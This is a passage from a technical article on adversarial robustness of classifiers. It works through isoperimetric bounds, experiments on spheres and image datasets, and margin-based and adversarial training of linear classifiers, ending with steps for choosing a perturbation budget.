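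The proof uses only one property of the classifier, the area of R. With ten classes, at most one can cover more than half of the sphere, so the theorem applies to at least nine. If each of two classes is spread evenly over its own half-sphere, V is 2 and at least 97.5% of inputs are vulnerable at ε = 0.1. The actual figure for a linear classifier is 99.5%.

The table shows how strong the bound is at d = 784, and how large V can be before the guarantee disappears (arithmetic).

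| ε | Guaranteed share within ε of a half | Exact share for a half-sphere | V at which the guarantee reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76% | 91.9% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 80 |
| 0.15 | 99.99% | 99.999% | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 10 million |

### Concentrated classes

Suppose class +1 is spread evenly over the cap w·x ≥ 0.1 at d = 784, and class −1 over the opposite cap. Each cap covers about 0.25% of the sphere, so V is about 400. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 1 − 400 × 0.0125 = −4, which gives no information. The homogeneous classifier with weights w classifies every input correctly, and no perturbation of angular length 0.1 changes its output, because every input lies at least arcsin 0.1 ≈ 0.1002 from the boundary.

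This safety ends abruptly as ε grows, because most of the cap's area lies close to its edge. At ε = 0.15 an attacker can change the output for more than 99% of the class, and the theorem guarantees at least 96%. Concentrating a class therefore raises the ε at which the sphere's geometry makes it vulnerable. In this example, the theorem gives no guarantee below about ε = 0.12.

In high dimensions V can become enormous without a class looking especially concentrated. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the cube, with U as the density factor. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector gives a uniform point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that a random image from a class assigned at most half of the cube is misclassified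 or vulnerable at L2 distance ε with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Their theorem prints 2π in the exponent by mistake, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects it. For a uniform class, U is 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3% in any dimension. A distance of 1 is short, since two random images with 784 pixels are about 11.4 apart.

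If the class avoids only the darkest tenth of each pixel's range and is uniform over the rest, its volume is 0.9⁷⁸⁴, so U is about 7 × 10³⁵ and the theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 5. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension, their volume is zero and U is infinite. For that case, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every image, which gives the class a positive volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images.

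They also consider a classifier that may answer "don't know". It could label only a small part of the space and so avoid confusing one class with another, but an attacker could still push images into the unlabelled part.

### Concentric spheres

Shafahi's theorem covers any change of output away from the true class. Gilmer and colleagues instead asked how far a typical input is from the nearest misclassified one. Their inputs have 500 dimensions and lie on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere an input comes from. A linear classifier cannot separate the two spheres, but a spherical boundary with the same centre and any radius between 1 and 1.3 separates them perfectly.

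They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 50 million inputs. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. They then searched for errors using gradient steps that kept the input's length fixed, so the true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

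Their theorem explains why errors this rare can be this close. Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the average distance to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap. The cap with share μ starts where w·x is about α/√d, with α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), while most of the sphere lies near w·x = 0. So for small μ, and whatever the model, the average distance is at most about

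Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

At d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 2.33/22.4 = 0.104. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower. The formula is meant for accurate models. At an error rate of μ = 50%, it gives zero, although the average distance to a half-sphere is about 0.018.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models to see how close real networks come to this limit, using training sets of different sizes and three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum. The network with no observed errors was too accurate for its error rate to be measured, but the rate is below 3 in 10 million on the inner sphere with 95% confidence. A cap that small would be at least 0.22 from the average point, so the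 network's errors were somewhat closer than the geometry required.

A linear classifier's errors are much closer to the average input than the same share of errors gathered in a cap. If the true classes are two half-spheres at d = 784 and a homogeneous linear classifier has an error rate of 1%, its errors lie in two thin wedges along the whole boundary. The average distance to the nearest error works out to about 0.028, compared with 0.083 for the cap. The linear classifier is optimal for making outputs hard to change, but its errors are so spread out that nearly every input has one close by.

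Errors on the concentric spheres were avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, the set where α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1 for rotated coordinates z. The network makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1, and with unlimited training data it reached such a solution. With a million training inputs, most coefficients were outside this range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 out of 500), yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. On a typical input, the effects of the coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the input along a direction whose coefficient is outside the range.

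### Concentration in real images

On the concentric spheres, any model with a measurable error rate has errors near most inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found that the same argument fails for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The sphere has the same variance in every direction, whereas the digits vary mostly along about 100 of their 784 principal components. A half-space perpendicular to the component with the most variance contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to this half-space was 6.59. A 1% error rate on these images therefore doesn't guarantee that the average distance to an error is less than 6.59.

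Trained networks had average distances to the nearest error well below this one. The distance was 1.3 for a standard network with an error rate of 0.7%. It was an estimated 5.0 for a network trained on attacked images, although that network had a higher error rate of 1.4%. Robustness on MNIST can therefore increase without a lower error rate.

The effect of unequal variances can be calculated for normal data. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove that if a region has probability μ, its L2 neighbourhood has probability at least

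Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

where σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. A half-space perpendicular to that direction reaches the limit. Take μ = 5% and ε = 0.1, with inputs of length about 1 in 784 dimensions. If the variance is equal in all directions, σ is 1/28 and the neighbourhood covers at least 88% of the data. If half of the total variance lies along one direction, σ is 0.71 and the neighbourhood can be as small as 6.6% (arithmetic).

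Prescott and colleagues used this idea to estimate concentration in real datasets. They searched for a half-space that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible in its neighbourhood. On normally distributed data, where the right answer is 84.13%, the method gave 84.18%. For the image datasets, they limited the change to each pixel instead of the L2 length. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, they found a half-space that contained 5.2% of test images, and its neighbourhood contained 6.3%. The best region from an earlier method contained 5.9%, and its neighbourhood contained 18.1%.

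Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets. The half-space supports this conclusion only under the error-region definition, which implies that a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. It shows that a classifier could make 5% errors and still have no error near most images. One could build that classifier by changing the true labels inside the half-space, but they acknowledge that there may be no training method that can learn it.

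### Whether dimension is to blame

On the unit sphere, uniform inputs get closer to the boundary as d grows, which suggests that larger images are harder to defend. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST images, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by b², but it multiplies the limit on robustness only by b, the same factor by which the images' L2 norm grows. If every classifier for the original images is vulnerable at distance ε with probability at least p, then every classifier for the enlarged images is vulnerable at distance bε with probability at least p, and the converse also holds.

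The proof converts images from one size to the other. Enlarging a perturbation multiplies its length by b. Averaging each block of a large perturbation divides its length by at least b, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. A classifier for either size can therefore be used on the other. After scaling to length one, enlarged digits are exactly as robust as the originals, because the growth in V offsets the higher dimension.

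Ordinary training did not reach this limit, and networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to attack. Networks trained on attacked images behaved as the theorem predicts. The length of the perturbation needed roughly doubled from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56, and again from 56 × 56 to 112 × 112. Networks for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which would give them a lower density factor. They infer this from the weaker correlation between neighbouring pixels and did not measure the factor itself.

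Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images instead. They used images of vegetable seeds, food images, and AI-generated images labelled with the program that made them. For each set, they trained 16 models at each of four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, combining four architectures with four training or defence methods.

The researchers first estimated each class's volume in the cube from the smallest box around its images, aligned with their principal components. For seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average class filled a volume of about e^(−2.91d), with d = 27,648. At that volume, the cube theorem gives no guarantee unless the mean squared change per pixel exceeds 0.93, out of a possible 1. The true volumes may be larger, because each seed class had only 300 original photographs, which the researchers altered in 100 ways to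 get enough data. But successful attacks needed a mean squared change of only about 10⁻⁴ or less, so the estimate would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the theorem to apply.

Attacks still became easier as the images grew. For the most robust model at each image size, the table gives the L2 length of the change that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These lengths are calculated from the reported pixel changes.

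| Images | Length at 64 × 64 | Length at 400 × 400 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.9 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Food | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| AI-generated | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The images become about 6.25 times as long. If robustness grew by the same factor, as it does when pixels are copied, the ratio would be 6.25. For uniform images in the cube, the guaranteed distance does not depend on dimension, so its ratio is 1. The measured ratios lie in between, so the perturbations shrank relative to the length of the image by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8.

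Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible. The averaging argument suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to the network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so an attack on this combination would need at least as large a change per pixel as an attack on the small network. For the food images, the change needed against the small network is 3.7 times the change that was enough against the best 256 × 256 network they tested. This comparison is approximate because they shrank images by interpolation instead of block averaging. The combination would also be only as accurate as the small network.

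The same paper extends the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular class. If the target class covers at least a share v of the cube, an extra distance of √(ln(1/v)/π) expands it to half of the cube, and the usual argument then applies. For v = 10% the extra distance is 0.86 in any dimension, which becomes negligible when the budget grows with √d. This result also assumes that U stays bounded, which the measured classes violate. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones. The ratio fell as the seed and food images grew, but not consistently for the AI-generated ones.

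### Random networks

A different use of isoperimetry needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, fixes one input and draws the network's weights at random. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and the input has d channels at each position, such as the three colour values of a pixel. (A network that connects every unit to the whole input counts as having one position, and d is then the full dimension.)

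Suppose the distribution of the first layer's weights favours no direction and every activation function is odd, meaning that negating its input negates its output. Applying the same rotation to the channels at every position then gives an input that behaves as the original would in a newly drawn network. Negating the input negates the score, and when d is even, negation is itself a rotation. Positive and negative scores are therefore equally common among the rotated versions of the input, and an isoperimetric inequality for rotations shows that most of these versions are close to one whose score has the opposite sign.

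By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the score is zero or a perturbation of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length changes the score's sign. The limit on the perturbation's size is lower for inputs whose channels vary a lot between positions. The later layers can have any width and depth, and their weights need not be random.

For a probability of 99%, τ has to be about 13, so with one position and d = 784 the perturbation is at most 47% of the input's length. For linear classifiers with random weights, which are a special case, the calculated distance to the boundary is at most 9.2% of the input's length in 99% of cases. The guarantee therefore has the right dependence on d but a loose constant. It is also no use for ordinary colour images at the first layer, because it needs an even number of channels and they have three. With four channels, the limit would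 be over nine times the input's length.

Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU networks, which are more common but do not have odd activations. The result requires a fixed number of layers, independent normal weights, inputs with the same length at every position, and a number of channels that grows faster than the logarithm of the input's total size. The proofs show that a perturbation exists but not how to find it. They do not cover trained networks, because training gives the first layer's weights preferred directions.

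## Training a linear classifier for larger distances

A linear classifier can be trained to maximise either the smallest signed distance or the average signed distance. The two aims often lead to different weights, and neither is the same as minimising robust error at a chosen ε.

### The smallest distance or the average

For a homogeneous classifier, the signed distance from an input x with label y to the decision boundary is w·(yx)/||w||. So if we multiply every input by its label, the task is to find a direction w that has a large dot product with all the vectors yx.

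The mean signed distance is w·m/||w||, where m is the mean of the vectors yx. As in the class-mean bound, it is largest when w points along m, and its maximum is ||m||. Finding this classifier takes one pass over the data.

A support vector machine maximises the smallest signed distance instead. If w is scaled so that the smallest signed score is 1, the margin is 1/||w||, and the problem becomes

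minimise ||w||² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training input.

This problem is convex and has a single solution whenever a homogeneous classifier can separate the classes. The solution depends only on the support vectors, which are the inputs whose constraints hold with equality.

Suppose four unit vectors yx lie in a plane, three at 0° and one at 80°. Their mean has length 0.831 and points at 17.2°. The maximum-margin solution is w = (1, 0.839), which points at 40°, halfway between the two groups. Its length is 1.305, so the margin is 1/1.305 = 0.766.

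| Direction of w | Distance of the three | Distance of the one | Mean | Robust error at ε = 0.5 | Robust error at ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2° (mean) | 0.955 | 0.458 | 0.831 | 25% | 25% |
| 40° (maximum margin) | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0% | 100% |

The maximum-margin direction is better at the smaller budget and much worse at the larger one. Another 1,000 inputs at 0° would not change the maximum-margin direction, but they would move the mean direction almost to 0° and leave the input at 80° only 0.17 from the mean direction's boundary. On the unit sphere, the angular distance from an input to a homogeneous classifier's boundary is the arcsine of the flat distance. Because the arcsine is increasing, the same classifier has the largest margin by both measures, here 0.766 in flat space and 0.873 radians on the sphere.

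If no hyperplane separates the classes, the constraints have no solution. The usual remedy is to drop them and minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), summed over the training points, plus a penalty on ||w||.

### The worst perturbation inside the loss

Adversarial training perturbs each training input in the direction that hurts most and then trains on the result. For a linear classifier this takes no search. A perturbation r of length at most ε changes the signed score y f(x) by y w·r, which is never below −ε||w|| and equals it when r = −εy w/||w||. If the loss ℓ decreases as the signed score rises, the largest loss the attacker can cause is therefore

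ℓ(y f(x) − ε||w||).

Charles, Wright and colleagues prove this identity in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) and show that the new loss is convex in the weights if the old one was. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (3, 2) with label +1, the score is 12. A budget of 1 lowers it to 12 − 5 = 7, and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−score)) rises from 0.000006 to 0.0009.

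If the classifier works on standardised features but ε is in original units, ||w|| needs the same correction here as in the distance formula.

When the perturbed input must stay on the unit sphere and ε is an angle, a homogeneous classifier has a similar identity. Let w⊥ be the part of w perpendicular to x. The attacker can lower the signed score to

y w·x cos ε − ||w⊥|| sin ε,

provided ε is not so large that it carries x past the point of the sphere with the lowest score. For a unit vector w with w·x = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.517, while the flat identity gives 0.5. The loss is still convex in w, because ||w⊥|| is.

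### Comparison with a norm penalty

Ordinary regularisation adds a multiple of ||w|| or ||w||² to the total loss. Adversarial training puts ε||w|| inside the loss for each input, where it has no effect on inputs that the classifier already gets right by a large enough margin.

With the hinge loss and a weight vector w of length 5, four inputs with signed scores of 12, 3, 1.2 and −1 have a total loss of 2, all of it from the last input. If an attacker can move every input by 0.1, each score falls by 0.5. The last two losses become 0.3 and 2.5, and the total rises to 2.8. If the attacker can instead divide a total distance of 0.4 among the inputs in any way, the most damaging choice is to move only the misclassified input. Its score falls by 2 and the total loss rises to 4, which is the original 2 plus 0.4||w||.

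*Robustness and regularization of support vector machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) proves that this second kind of attack is equivalent to a norm penalty. If the attacker divides a total length c among the inputs, minimising the worst-case hinge loss is the same as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus c||w||. Each unit of length raises the total loss by at most ||w||, and the attacker can reach this bound by using the whole length on an input whose loss is already positive. Such an input exists because the theorem assumes that no hyperplane separates the training data. The equivalence can fail if the data are separable or if each input has its own limit.

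With the exponential loss e^(−y w·x), a separate budget for each input also leads to a norm penalty. The perturbation multiplies every input's loss by the same factor, e^(ε||w||), so the logarithm of the adversarial loss is the logarithm of the ordinary loss plus ε||w||. Setting the gradient to zero shows that any non-zero minimiser of the adversarial loss also minimises the ordinary loss plus λ||w||, where λ is ε times the ordinary loss at the solution. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, state that a finite minimiser exists only if ε exceeds the largest attainable margin. Below that value, the adversarial loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only as ||w|| grows without limit.

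### The perceptron's mistake bound

The perceptron starts from w = 0 and adds yx to w whenever it misclassifies an input x with label y or the score is zero. Suppose all inputs have length one and some unit vector w\* separates them with margin γ. Then, by Novikoff's bound, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes in total, however many times it goes through the data.

The proof bounds w·w\* from below and ||w|| from above. Each mistake raises w·w\* by y x·w\*, which is at least γ, so after T mistakes w·w\* is at least Tγ. Each mistake also changes ||w||² by 2y w·x + 1. Since y w·x is zero or negative at a mistake, this change is at most 1, so after T mistakes ||w|| is at most √T. Because w\* is a unit vector, w·w\* cannot exceed ||w||. Therefore Tγ ≤ √T, which gives T ≤ 1/γ².

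In the four-input example, the bound on the number of mistakes, 1/γ², is 1.70, so the perceptron makes a single mistake. If the first input it sees is at 0°, w becomes (1, 0), which classifies everything correctly. The input at 80° is then only 0.174 from the boundary, less than a quarter of the attainable 0.766, because the bound does not limit how small the final margin can be.

Charles and colleagues modify the rule to aim for a margin of ε. Their version updates whenever the signed distance is ε or less, and it adds yx − εw/||w||, which is yx after the worst perturbation. Each update raises w·w\* by at least γ − ε and ||w||² by at most (1 + ε)², so the same argument gives at most

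((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

updates, after which the margin is at least ε. With ε = 0.5 the bound for the example is 31 updates. Starting with an input at 0°, the method needs two and stops with a margin of 0.56. The bound grows quickly as ε nears γ. For γ = 0.1, it is 441 at ε = 0.05 and 11,881 at ε = 0.09.

### Why gradient descent is slow to widen the margin

On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin direction, although the loss has no margin term. Each step adds a weighted sum of the vectors yx to w, and when the signed scores y w·x are large, the weights are close to e^(−y w·x). As w grows, the inputs with the smallest signed scores get nearly all the weight. In the long run w is therefore a positive combination of the vectors yx for the inputs closest to the boundary, as is the support vector machine's solution. Soudry and colleagues proved this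 convergence in 2018.

The same weights make training slow because they shrink as the scores rise, so ||w|| grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The four-input example shows how slow this is. Use the exponential loss and a step size of 1. The direction settles once the three inputs at 0° and the one at 80° pull equally hard, which happens when their scores differ by ln 3. If w is at an angle ψ from the 40° direction, the scores differ by 2||w|| sin 40° sin ψ, so

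sin ψ ≈ 0.85/||w||.

The weight vector must reach a length of 9.8 to come within 5° of the maximum-margin direction, which takes about 3,500 steps. Coming within 2° takes about 270 million steps, and within 1° about 4 × 10¹⁶ (arithmetic).

Adversarial training with ε below γ speeds this up because it subtracts ε||w|| from every score. The scores that determine the training points' weights then rise in proportion to γ − ε instead of γ, so ||w|| has to grow much further before those weights become small. With ε = 0.7, the example comes within 1° after about 6,000 steps.

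Li and colleagues prove a general version. If ε approaches γ at a suitable rate as the planned number of steps T increases, the direction of w converges at a rate of about 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for training on unperturbed inputs. The theorem assumes that the support vectors span the whole space. Setting the budget ε also requires knowing γ in advance, and γ is what a support vector machine would compute. For a fixed ε, the length of w still grows only logarithmically, though with a larger constant. In a test on four points in the plane, with ε at 95% of γ and 25,000 steps, adversarial training approached the maximum-margin direction much faster than ordinary training.

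Charles and colleagues study how long training takes to reach a margin of ε. For gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss, the number of steps grows only polynomially in 1/(γ − ε) and in the number of training inputs. They also show that training can stop once the mean adversarial loss over n inputs is at most (ln 2)/n, because then no single input can have a loss above ln 2, so every signed distance is at least ε.

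Their example of slow ordinary training has a single input, (1, 0) with label +1, and a poor starting point, w = (0, c). The gradient never changes the second weight, so to reach a signed distance of ε, the first weight must rise to cε/√(1 − ε²), and it grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With c = 10 and ε = 0.9, this takes about 900 million steps of size 1. The theorem's lower bound of e^(c/(1 − ε)) steps, or e¹⁰⁰ here, is too high, but the number of steps does grow exponentially with c. Adversarial training from the same start also shrinks the second weight, and by calculation it reaches the same distance in 13 steps.

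Training speed depends on the gradient steps as well as on the perturbed inputs. Charles and colleagues consider a method that, in each round, picks any classifier that separates all the perturbed inputs collected so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the dimension. Their example has two training inputs, on opposite sides of the origin. In high dimensions, there are exponentially many directions that are far apart from one another and nearly parallel to the boundary of the next poor classifier. Each round can therefore rule out one poor direction and leave another available.

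In experiments on separable data, including two species from the Iris dataset, adversarial training quickly reached a margin equal to its perturbation budget. After that, the margin grew slowly, as it does in ordinary training.

### Budgets above the attainable margin

If ε exceeds γ, no linear classifier can keep every training input at least ε from its decision boundary. The modified perceptron then never stops, and the speed guarantees no longer apply. The adversarial loss has a finite minimiser, which trades some distance at the hardest inputs for more distance elsewhere.

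The table shows the minimiser for the four-input example with the exponential loss (arithmetic).

| Training budget ε | Direction of w | Length of w | Smallest signed distance | Mean signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.766 | Tends to 40° | Grows without limit | Tends to 0.766 | Tends to 0.766 |
| 0.77 | 34° | 6.6 | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| 0.8 | 23° | 0.94 | 0.548 | 0.826 |
| 0.831 or more | None | 0 | None | None |

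As ε increases from 0.766 to 0.831, the solution moves from the maximum-margin direction towards the mean direction. This is not necessarily a failure, because at ε = 0.8 the trained classifier protects three of the four inputs, while the maximum-margin classifier protects none.

Training fails at ε = 0.831, where the weights collapse to zero. Near w = 0, the mean adversarial loss changes in proportion to ε||w|| − w·m, where m is again the mean of the vectors yx. If ε is at least ||m||, this is never negative, so no small step away from zero reduces the loss, and because the loss is convex, no large step does either. The argument holds for any convex loss that is decreasing and smooth at zero, and adding a penalty on ||w||² does not change the threshold. Useful classifiers still exist beyond the threshold. At ε = 0.9, the classifier whose weights point in the mean direction has a robust error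 of 25%.

With the logistic loss and a fitted intercept, the threshold is half the distance between the class means, whatever the class sizes. The same quantity limits the average robustness of an error-free linear classifier. For the digits 4 and 5 scaled to length one, the threshold is 0.14, so adversarial training at a budget of 0.15 would return a classifier whose output does not depend on the image. If the loss has converged and the weights are near zero, the budget is probably above the threshold.

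### How many training inputs robustness needs

When labels are noisy or classes overlap, the aim is to find a classifier whose robust error is close to the lowest any linear classifier can achieve. The number of training inputs and the computing time this requires behave very differently.

In the worst case, robust learning needs about as many inputs as ordinary learning. The reason is that the two problems have the same VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the rules in a class can produce every possible pattern of outcomes. If ||w|| = 1, an input counts towards robust error exactly when

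w·(yx) + by ≤ ε.

This is a linear rule with a fixed threshold on the d + 1 numbers in yx and y, so its VC dimension is at most d + 1, the same as for ordinary linear classifiers with an intercept. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, use this bound to conclude that a number of inputs proportional to d/a² is enough for every linear classifier's robust error on the training set to be within a of its true robust error. For d = 784 and a = 0.05, this is about 314,000 inputs, ignoring constants.

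The sample size need not depend on d if success is measured at a slightly smaller budget. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) gives a sample size proportional to 1/(a²ε²) for inputs of length at most one. At ε = 0.1 and a = 0.05, this is 40,000, again ignoring constants.

These comparisons are for the worst case over all distributions, and robustness can require more data on particular distributions. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study classes that a linear classifier can separate with a margin of at least ε. They show that for every learning method there is such a distribution on which its expected robust error after training on n inputs is at least of order d/n. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier has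 an ordinary error of order ρ²/n, where ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the margin. An ordinary test can therefore miss errors that appear only under attack. The gap is clear only when d is well above ρ², which is more than 400 because the theorem requires ρ to be above 20.

If the classes are separable with a margin of ε + g, the robust error no longer has to depend on d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a method whose robust error is of order Δ²/(g²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. The extra margin g thus greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

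### How long the computation takes

When a linear classifier with no robust errors exists, standard optimisation methods can find one in polynomial time, because the constraints y f(x) ≥ ε||w|| are convex. Montasser and colleagues extend this result to random label noise, where every label has the same probability of being wrong.

The problem becomes hard when the errors can fall anywhere. Let OPT be the lowest robust error of any homogeneous linear classifier at budget ε. The 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives an algorithm that finds a linear classifier with a robust error of at most 1.01 × OPT + a, measured at a budget of 0.99ε. Its running time is polynomial in d and 1/a but multiplied by a factor of roughly

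2^(1/ε²).

At ε = 0.3 this factor is about 2,000, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 10³⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. The paper also shows that no algorithm that outputs a linear classifier can do much better in the worst case, even if it only needs to come within a constant factor of OPT. This lower bound assumes a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

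A simpler algorithm shows where the exponential comes from. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) start from a learner with a mistake bound like the perceptron's. In each round, their algorithm picks a random training input that the current classifier gets wrong at a slightly reduced budget, and gives it to the learner. Even the best classifier gets some of these inputs wrong, and those would mislead the learner. But if the current robust error is above (1 + δ) × OPT, the best classifier gets at least about a δ/2 fraction of the candidate inputs right.

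If every pick is a good one, the mistake bound guarantees success after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The probability of that many good picks in a row is exponentially small, so the algorithm must restart exponentially many times and keep the best result.

Adversarial training avoids this problem by minimising a convex loss instead of the number of errors, but its guarantee is weaker. In the 2019 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a perceptron result that gives an ordinary error of about 1/ε times OPT. With ε = 0.1 and OPT = 1%, that allows an error of 10%.

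Assumptions about the distribution can replace the exponential dependence on 1/ε² with another one. In their 2025 paper, Lange and Vasilyan assume that the inputs have a log-concave density, which has a single peak and falls away smoothly, with the same variance in every direction and thin tails. The standard normal distribution is an example. For a perturbation length r and a tolerance a, their algorithm returns a classifier with

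- an error at most a constant times a above that of the best linear classifier, and
- a boundary volume, the share of inputs that a perturbation of length r can move to another class, of at most a constant times r + a.

The algorithm produces a nonlinear classifier. It fits a polynomial while limiting how often random noise changes the polynomial's value, then converts that value into a class using four different thresholds in different parts of the space. The last step, essentially randomized smoothing, changes the output wherever random perturbations would often change it.

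The time and the number of inputs are both about d^(1/a²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. At d = 784 and a = 0.1 this is about 10²⁸⁹, so the result is only theoretical. It is still an improvement for this kind of data, because a perturbation of length 1 on inputs of length √d corresponds to ε = 1/√d on the unit sphere, and a factor of 2^(1/ε²) would then be exponential in d.

### What exact models say about the training budget and the penalty

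The training budget can differ from the budget one expects to face, and Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) treat the two as separate quantities in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. Their inputs are normally distributed, a true linear rule produces the labels, possibly with noise, and the classifier minimises the adversarial loss plus a penalty on ||w||². When n and d both grow at a fixed ratio, the trained classifier's errors converge to values that depend on only a few numbers, which one can calculate without training a classifier.

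Suppose every coordinate has variance 1, the labels have no noise, and the attacker has an L2 budget ε. If θ is again the angle between the learned and true weights, the error is θ/π and the attack adds

∫ 2Φ(v cot θ) φ(v) dv, with v running from 0 to ε,

where φ is the standard normal density. For θ = 18° and ε = 0.5, the error is 10% and the attack adds 28.9 points, for a robust error of 38.9%. A perfect classifier has no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 38.3%. (On the unit sphere at d = 784, this budget is about 0.018.)

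The training budget and the penalty matter here only because they change θ, and even a perfect θ barely reduces the robust error. Consistent with this, Tanner and colleagues report that every kind of adversarial training performs the same when all features are of one type and data are plentiful.

Their main model therefore divides the features into blocks that differ in variance, importance for the label, and exposure to attack. The trainer can protect some blocks more than others. They find that some directions can be defended without losing accuracy, while defending others involves a trade-off like the one for normal classes with unequal variances. They also find that protecting easily attacked features has advantages, and that protecting all features uniformly is an effective defence. For L2 attacks, uniform protection is the term ε||w||.

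The choice of penalty depends on the attack. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, recommend penalising the dual norm of w, which is the norm in the distance formula for that attack. This is the L2 norm for L2 attacks and the sum of the absolute weights for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. They report that the right penalty can significantly improve both robustness and accuracy, and that the choice matters more as perturbations get larger and data scarcer. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) give the same advice for consistent perturbations.

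These results assume normally distributed inputs and very large n and d. They support using an L2 penalty against L2 attacks, but they don't provide a training budget for a real dataset, so one has to find it by testing.

### Choosing ε and checking the result

1. **Set the target budget before training.** Take it from what an attacker can do, in the units of the original input. If many pairs of training inputs from opposite classes are less than 2ε apart, or if people would relabel the perturbed inputs, the budget is too large.

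2. **Compare it with two numbers from the training data.** They are the largest attainable margin γ, from a support vector machine, and half the distance between the class means. If ε is below γ, the support vector machine already has no robust errors on the training data. If ε is between the two numbers, adversarial training will sacrifice some inputs. Above the second number, the logistic version returns zero weights, so the training budget has to be smaller than the target.

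3. **Train over a grid.** Try several training budgets from zero up to the class-mean limit, each with several strengths of the L2 penalty. Include the support vector machine and the mean direction for comparison, because both are cheap.

4. **Choose by robust error on a validation set.** Use the target ε for every candidate, whatever budget it was trained with. The signed distances give it directly, so no attack is necessary. Comparing adversarial losses instead would be misleading, since each training budget defines a different loss.

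5. **Measure the chosen classifier once on a separate test set.** The validation figure is too optimistic after a search over many candidates. With 1,000 test inputs and a robust error of 20%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so smaller differences between classifiers are weak evidence unless both are tested on the same inputs.

6. **Report the curve of robust error against ε for each true class.** Check a few of the distances by applying the perturbations. If robust error is much higher on the test set than on the training set, try a stronger penalty or collect more data before raising the training budget.
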